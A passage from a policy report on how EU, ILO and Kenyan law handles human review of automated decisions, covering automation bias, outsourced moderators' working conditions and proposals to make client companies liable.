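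These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, and a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies therefore have over a year before a regulator can penalise them for giving an overseer too little authority. Once the duties apply, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

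### Deference to automated advice

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Awareness may not prevent the bias, and an inspector would struggle to prove that an overseer was unaware of it.

The bias can be large. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's *Automation bias* (2012) reviewed research mostly from medicine and found that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, compared with no advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists given a wrong suggestion chose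 correctly only 20% of the time.

Reviewers can also introduce mistakes. Suppose an AI system classifies 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong. At the rates for very experienced radiologists, reviewers would correct 46 of the errors but misclassify about 160 of the 900 scans the system got right. This is only an illustration, because the radiologists had to choose between several similar categories and might have relied more on a system they knew to be that accurate. But an audit that counts only the errors reviewers catch will exaggerate their value.

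In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to help when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. These results support keeping a Kikuyu speaker to check software that handles Kikuyu badly, but not adding a hurried reviewer to every system.

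Some studies have found less deference to algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, found that people in the Netherlands, including civil servants, were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied staff in Pennsylvania who screened calls about child abuse. The staff were more likely to override a family's risk score when a technical fault had made it wrong. They had other information about the families and the authority to disagree with the software.

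The authority to overrule a system may not be enough to make human review effective. In Poland, job-centre clerks could overrule software that sorted unemployed people into groups for different kinds of support. They changed fewer than one in 100 of its decisions, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Clerks may have lacked the time to look closely, or feared having to justify a change to their managers.

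### A reviewer with 50 seconds and a script

In a hypothetical case, a German bank uses AI to assess loan applications and pays a firm in Manila to review the refusals. The reviewer has 50 seconds for each. Under her script, she must confirm the refusal unless a document is missing.

Under the GDPR, the refusals would almost certainly still count as solely automated, because the reviewer can't change the result on its merits. The bank would need to rely on one of the exceptions and give customers who object a reviewer with real authority. From December 2027 it would also be breaking the AI Act, because she lacks the authority to override the system. In both cases the bank would be liable, not the reviewer.

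The Digital Services Act would restrict her employer's clients less. Suppose she handles complaints for a video app instead. If her script tells her to reject every complaint when the software is at least 90% confident, the software is in effect making the decision, and the app is probably breaking Article 20(6). But if the script only explains how to apply the app's rules, and she can restore a video that complies with them, the arrangement could be lawful. She would have no power to question a bad rule, but the article does not require that. The act requires platforms to handle complaints diligently, so a user could argue that 50 seconds is too short to review a ten-minute video, but the act sets no minimum review time.

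If the bank let her overturn any refusal but kept the 50-second limit, the arrangement would look much better on paper, but a regulator would have to find out whether she could use her new authority. In a shift of seven and a half hours, she could review 540 refusals. If 27 of them were wrong and she overturned three, she would have missed at least 24. But the bank could reply that only three were wrong, and the regulator could not tell from her overturn rate who was right.

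*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares two ways to check such an arrangement. A checklist takes little work, but would show only that the reviewer had training and a button marked "override". Testing how well she catches errors takes more work but gives better evidence. For example, a regulator could add 20 wrongly refused applications to her queue without telling her, then repeat the test with a longer time limit. If she caught two of the 20 with 50 seconds per application and 15 with five minutes, the bank would struggle to argue that 50 seconds was enough for a meaningful review.

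## Laws and proposals to make the contracting company answer

Europe's rules on human review make a bank or platform liable for a careless check, but they give reviewers no rights as workers. Labour law protects reviewers, but mainly against the outsourcing firm, and it doesn't help people harmed by a reviewer's mistake. Several new laws and proposals would extend responsibility to the company that buys the work, though a bill in Kenya might reduce it.

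### The ILO's platform-work convention

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labour standards, adopted the first global treaty on work organised through digital platforms. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026), the treaty covers online data labelling and content moderation as well as taxi rides and deliveries. Negotiators ran out of time to finish a non-binding recommendation with more detailed guidance.

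The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and comes into force a year after the second ratification. No country appears to have ratified it yet, so it could come into force in December 2027 at the earliest. In September, unions in Mauritius were still lobbying their labour minister, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. The United States voted against the treaty, and the law firm Littler, in *ILO adopts convention governing platform workers*, considers American ratification unlikely. India abstained, the National Law Review reports.

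American companies could still have duties under the treaty, because each country that ratifies it must apply it to platforms that operate and people who work in its territory. Ratification by Kenya would therefore matter more to an annotator in Nairobi than ratification by the United States.

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) defines a platform as a business that uses automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate paid work at a customer's request, which clearly covers Amazon's Mechanical Turk. An intermediary supplies the worker, either through contracts with both the platform and the worker or as part of a subcontracting chain. If a country allows intermediaries, it must decide which duties fall on them and which on the platform. De Stefano, a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, writes in *The ILO Decent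 Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (2026) that this should prevent responsibility from being lost in the subcontracting chain.

The definitions apply less clearly to Facebook's former moderation centre in Nairobi. Meta's software assigned the posts and timed the decisions, so the moderators could argue that Meta was the platform and Sama its intermediary. Meta could reply that it was only the customer, and the convention gives customers no duties. Sama might then be the platform, or the convention might not apply at all. Countries that want the convention to cover ordinary outsourcing should say so in their laws.

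Article 19's rule on work across borders is weak. It says that the law of the country where someone works should "preferably" govern their terms, taking the contract into account, unless national law or an international agreement provides otherwise. It does not say which country's courts should hear a dispute.

Article 21 of the convention requires easy access to effective remedies. De Stefano argues that countries therefore can't enforce a contract clause that sends a worker with a small claim to a distant court. This reading is sensible because a lawsuit in California would cost far more than the disputed pay of someone who earns 25 cents a task. But the convention does not state this explicitly, and a platform's lawyers would argue for a narrower reading. Employers' representatives welcomed the agreement for respecting national legal systems, according to The Nation Thailand.

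Workers would also gain the right to leave a situation they reasonably believe puts their health in imminent and serious danger. De Stefano thinks this should cover harmful content online. The right might have helped the moderator in Nairobi whose supervisor refused him a five-minute break after he saw a massacre, if he could show that continuing to work endangered his health.

Under the convention, workers could request a written explanation of significant automated decisions against them, and a review if the platform withholds their pay or closes their account. The platform would need "appropriate human involvement", which Vogt, of the workers' rights organisation Solidarity Center, takes to mean a competent person with the authority to change the outcome. But an annotator could use these rights only to question decisions about their own work, and the convention would not help someone whose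 post a moderator wrongly removed.

### The EU's Platform Work Directive

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive requires them to presume that a platform employs someone if the facts show that it directs and controls their work, though the platform can try to prove otherwise.

The directive is more specific than the ILO convention about intermediaries. It requires that someone hired through an intermediary have the same protection under the directive as someone with a direct contract. Countries must take measures to ensure this, including joint and several liability "where appropriate", a qualification that lets governments limit this liability. A platform that shares liability could not avoid paying just because its supplier had gone bankrupt.

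The directive applies to work done in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. It could help a gig worker who labels images in Lisbon, but not one who does the same task for the same platform in Nairobi. Like the ILO convention, it lets workers ask for an explanation of some automated decisions but gives no such right to people harmed by a wrong label.

### Supply-chain due diligence

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires large companies to look for human rights abuses, and to prevent or end them, in their own operations and supply chains, including at suppliers in other countries. The EU adopted the directive in 2024 and cut it back before any company had to comply. Negotiators agreed on the changes in December 2025, and the changes took effect in March 2026.

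| | Adopted in 2024 | After the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover |
| Foreign companies covered | Over €450 million in EU turnover | Over €1.5 billion in EU turnover |
| First companies must comply | July 2027 | July 2029 |
| Compensation | EU-wide rules on liability | National rules |
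| Limit on fines | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |

Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft are large enough to remain covered. Many smaller buyers of annotation are not.

The loss of the EU-wide liability rules matters more to moderators in Nairobi than the higher thresholds do. The original directive would have required courts in the EU to apply those rules even when foreign law governed the rest of the claim. Now a court would normally apply Kenyan law to an injury in Kenya, and the moderators would again have to show that Kenyan law makes Meta responsible. Even the original rules would not have made a company liable for harm that its suppliers alone had caused.

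Workers and their unions will still be able to complain to the company, which must say whether it accepts the complaint and why. They can also take evidence to a European regulator. People harmed by moderation might use the same procedure, because the directive also covers a company's own operations and lists the right to life among its protected rights. But answering a human rights complaint is different from explaining why a particular reviewer left a particular post up.

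The directive also regulates how companies leave suppliers. A company that wants to suspend a contract because of abuses must first consider whether leaving would do more harm than staying, and then try to limit the harm. If Meta had dropped Sama over its treatment of annotators, this rule would have required Meta to consider the 1,108 people who received redundancy notices. The rule does not apply when a company ends a contract over quality or price. Meta said only that Sama had not met its standards, so it is unclear whether the rule would have applied.

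### Kenya's outsourcing bill

Clause 11 of Kenya's *Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (Kenya Gazette, 2024) makes an outsourcing firm "responsible for any claim raised by an employee" about their contract, and stops the firm from defending itself by saying that another company benefited from the work. The bill is widely described as giving technology companies immunity from workers' lawsuits, but its published text does not say that.

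That wording supports the description in TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims*. Tech workers who petitioned against the bill argued that the clause would make outsourcing firms the only companies that workers can sue, according to Wanjiku's *Senate resists court challenge to tech firms’ immunity law* (2025). The union federation COTU also objected that the bill shields multinationals while placing too much liability on local firms, according to The Star's *Atwoli calls for Senate review of Business Laws Amendment Bill* (2025).

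The opponents have reason to worry, even though the clause doesn't say that only the outsourcing firm is responsible. Meta could argue that by making the outsourcing firm responsible, parliament meant to exempt the client. The clause also treats workers' use of the client's tools as normal. That would make it harder for a court to repeat the reasoning of Justice Ongaya, who relied partly on Meta's ownership of the moderators' software when he provisionally found that Meta employed them.

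Some claims against Meta would probably survive. Another judge, Justice Nduma, has held that a company can violate the constitutional rights of people it controls without having a contract with them, and an ordinary law can't remove those rights. The bill also contains nothing that applies it to existing lawsuits. Parliament could remove most of the doubt by adding a one-sentence provision that the outsourcing firm's liability does not reduce the client's.

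Without that sentence, workers might have a clear claim against a company that can't pay. The larger Nairobi lawsuit alone seeks about $65 million in fixed damages, and Sama has since lost Meta's glasses contract. Sama would also be paying damages over targets that the moderators say Meta set.

The bill has some benefits for workers. It explicitly includes remote staff of outsourcing firms in the definition of an employee and treats their homes as workplaces under health and safety law. Capital News reports that Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, told members that existing law assumed a physical office. But the definition still requires a wage or salary, so it may leave out gig workers paid by the task. Wycliffe Alutalala of the Africa Tech Workers Movement wants the bill to classify people hired online as employees, according to *How a new bill could deny gig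 workers employee protections* (Kipruto, 2026).

The Senate gave the bill its third reading on 7 August 2025, according to Mzalendo's parliamentary tracker (*The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024*). Tech workers and The Oversight Lab asked the High Court to stop it, arguing that senators had ignored the public's submissions. *Court declines to halt controversial business laws bill* (Lawi, 2026) reports that Justice Bahati Mwamuye dismissed the petition in June 2026 because the bill was not yet law and the National Assembly could still change it. In July the bill was at its second reading in the National Assembly, and it does not appear to have passed since. A different law with the same title, mostly about banking and business regulation, took effect in December 2024, according to EY's *Kenya enacts Business Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2025).

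### Why Kenya wants the work

Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits* reports that the bill is meant to make Kenya as attractive to outsourcing companies as India or the Philippines. Its sponsor, Senate majority leader Aaron Cheruiyot, said industry had asked for the changes, according to Kenyans.co.ke. The Standard's *Fury erupts over Bill silencing tech workers' rights* reports that he also said Kenyan labour law would still apply to employment disputes.

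The tech workers' petition gives a less favourable account. It says that Meta and Sama lobbied for protection after losing in the Court of Appeal in September 2024, and that in December the president promised to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. It also says that the majority leader confirmed that technology companies had threatened to withdraw investments. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights* summarises these claims. The government published the bill less than two months after the court's decision. This timing fits the petitioners' account but does not show who wrote the clause.

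A Kenyan court ruling in June 2026 gave outsourced workers the right to join unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplace, according to Omelo and Nyarianya in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*. This could help an outsourced cleaner in a factory whose own staff already have an agreement. It may do less for moderators, because Meta says it has no employees in Kenya, so there is probably no agreement for them to share. They would have to negotiate one with their outsourcing firm, which might be unable to change the client's targets.

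### Voluntary codes and disclosure

Companies can adopt a voluntary code without waiting for a law and apply it in every country where they buy work, but workers usually can't enforce it. Moderators in Nairobi who said managers refused them breaks had no right to enforce the terms on breaks in Meta's supplier contracts.

A code is more useful if unions can enforce it. After the Rana Plaza factory collapse killed more than 1,100 people in Bangladesh in 2013, clothing brands signed a safety agreement that let unions take them to arbitration. One brand settled such a case for $2.3 million in 2018. The brands also promised to keep buying from Bangladesh for at least two years, so that factories would not lose their customers for admitting problems. AI companies could choose to sign a similar binding agreement on pay, exposure to graphic content and time per item.

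Requiring companies to disclose where reviewers work would cost little. Nike began publishing a list of its suppliers' factories in 2005. With a similar list for moderation, regulators would know which centres to inspect. The list could also help people harmed by a moderation decision find a court to hear their case. Kenya's High Court accepted the Ethiopian hate-speech case because of the moderation centre in Nairobi.

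Location alone is a poor guide to quality, though, and disclosing it could encourage people to blame foreign workers for mistakes. Waymo, for example, has disclosed where its remote assistants work but not how often they are wrong. A more useful list would give each centre's employer, average time per decision and audited error rate.

### Joint liability

Joint liability would give workers more than disclosure would, because they could collect money from the client. The Philippine Labor Code already makes clients share responsibility for their contractors' unpaid wages. In 2017, however, the country's labour department said that its detailed rules on contracting were not meant for business process outsourcing, the industry that employs many of the world's offshore reviewers.

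To help the former moderators in Nairobi, joint liability would have to cover injuries and unfair dismissal as well as unpaid wages. A law limited to unpaid wages would not cover a moderator's psychiatric care. Clients would probably respond by requiring outsourcing firms to reimburse them, which would shift some of the cost back to those firms. The worker would still be better off, because the client would have to pay first and then recover the money from the outsourcing firm.

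Joint liability for employment claims does not help the person harmed by a wrong decision. The bank or platform may already be liable to that person, whose main difficulty is often finding out what went wrong. New EU product liability rules will help in some cases. They apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, and let courts order companies to disclose evidence. Someone injured by a defective AI product would not have to find the annotator whose label contributed to the defect. The rules cover death, injury and damage to property or data, but not a refused loan.

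| Measure | Whom it protects | Must a named company explain an individual error? |
|---|---|---|
| ILO convention | Platform workers in countries that ratify it | Only some automated decisions about the worker |
| Platform Work Directive | Platform workers in the EU | Only some automated decisions about the worker |
| Due diligence directive | Workers, and possibly people harmed by decisions | No, but the company must answer complaints about abuses |
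| Kenyan bill | Employees with a claim against an outsourcing firm | No |
| Voluntary codes | Usually workers | Only if the code requires it |
| Disclosure of locations | Both, indirectly | No |
| Joint liability for employment claims | Workers | No, though a lawsuit may uncover the cause |

Lawmakers could require the contracting company to explain its decisions after serious harm. The company would have to say whether software or a person made the decision, which rule applied, how long the review took and whether the reviewer could have changed the result, but it would not need to name the reviewer. Platforms in the EU must already give reasons for removing a post and say whether they used automation. A duty to explain why a dangerous post stayed up would have given Abrham Meareg some of the information he has spent four years seeking in court.

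### What better conditions would cost

Companies would have to pay for better conditions, though higher wages alone would add fairly little to the price of some contracts. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, but most of the workers took home no more than $1.44. Doubling that take-home pay would add $1.44 to the hourly price, or about 12%, before any extra tax.

Giving reviewers more time would cost much more. If Facebook's moderators had 100 seconds a post instead of 50, Meta would need twice as many people to review the same number of posts. The price Meta pays for moderation is not public, but at OpenAI's rate, another 200 moderators working 45 hours a week would cost about $5.9 million a year, which Meta could easily afford. A small company that buys a few thousand labels might not be able to afford a similar increase, or the lawyers needed to check its suppliers. This is a good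 reason to exempt small buyers from some paperwork, but a weaker reason to exempt them from compensating injured workers.

### If the work moves to another country

A more serious objection is that companies will leave any country that makes them liable. Moderation is easy to move, even to a place with too few local speakers of the required language, because an outsourcing firm can bring in Amharic or Zulu speakers from abroad, as Sama did. If Kenya alone raised its standards, it might lose jobs to a country that had not.

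Well over a thousand people lost their jobs when Meta's moderation and glasses contracts with Sama ended, and most of the team on the OpenAI contracts lost their bonuses when those ended. A campaign that improves conditions on paper can leave workers worse off if it also causes them to lose their income.

But these contracts ended without any new law making the client jointly liable, so weak liability did not protect the jobs either. Meta moved Facebook's moderation first to Majorel, another supplier in Nairobi, even though Motaung was already suing Meta in Kenya. Sama was still reviewing glasses footage for Meta in Nairobi in early 2026, more than a year after the Court of Appeal ruled that moderators could sue Meta there. Meta paused that work only after newspapers published the annotators' accounts. The timing suggests that Meta worried more about publicity, or what it revealed, than about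 Kenyan courts.

This evidence covers only a few contracts and can't show how many companies quietly chose another country because of the lawsuits. Meta's later use of moderators in Ghana could be partly an attempt to avoid Kenya. The fear that companies will relocate is reasonable, but these cases do not show that joint liability would destroy the industry.

Lawmakers can reduce the risk by attaching duties to the market where a company sells its product. If Meta moved moderators from Nairobi to Accra, it could keep its European users, so the EU's due diligence rules would still apply, but a Kenyan law would lose much of its effect. The ILO convention could help if competing countries all ratified it, but India's abstention makes that less likely.

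Laws could also make it more expensive for a client to end a large contract. The client could have to give several months' notice, contribute to redundancy pay and keep funding treatment for illnesses caused by the work. It could still change suppliers, but it would pay for some of the harm. The cost should depend on how long people had worked on the contract, or companies might avoid hiring in countries with such laws.

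Companies can also replace reviewers with software, as Meta is already doing. Higher labour costs might speed this up, and labour law would offer reviewers little protection once their jobs were gone. A duty to explain wrong decisions to the people they harm would apply whether a person or software made the decision, so a company could not avoid it by replacing reviewers.
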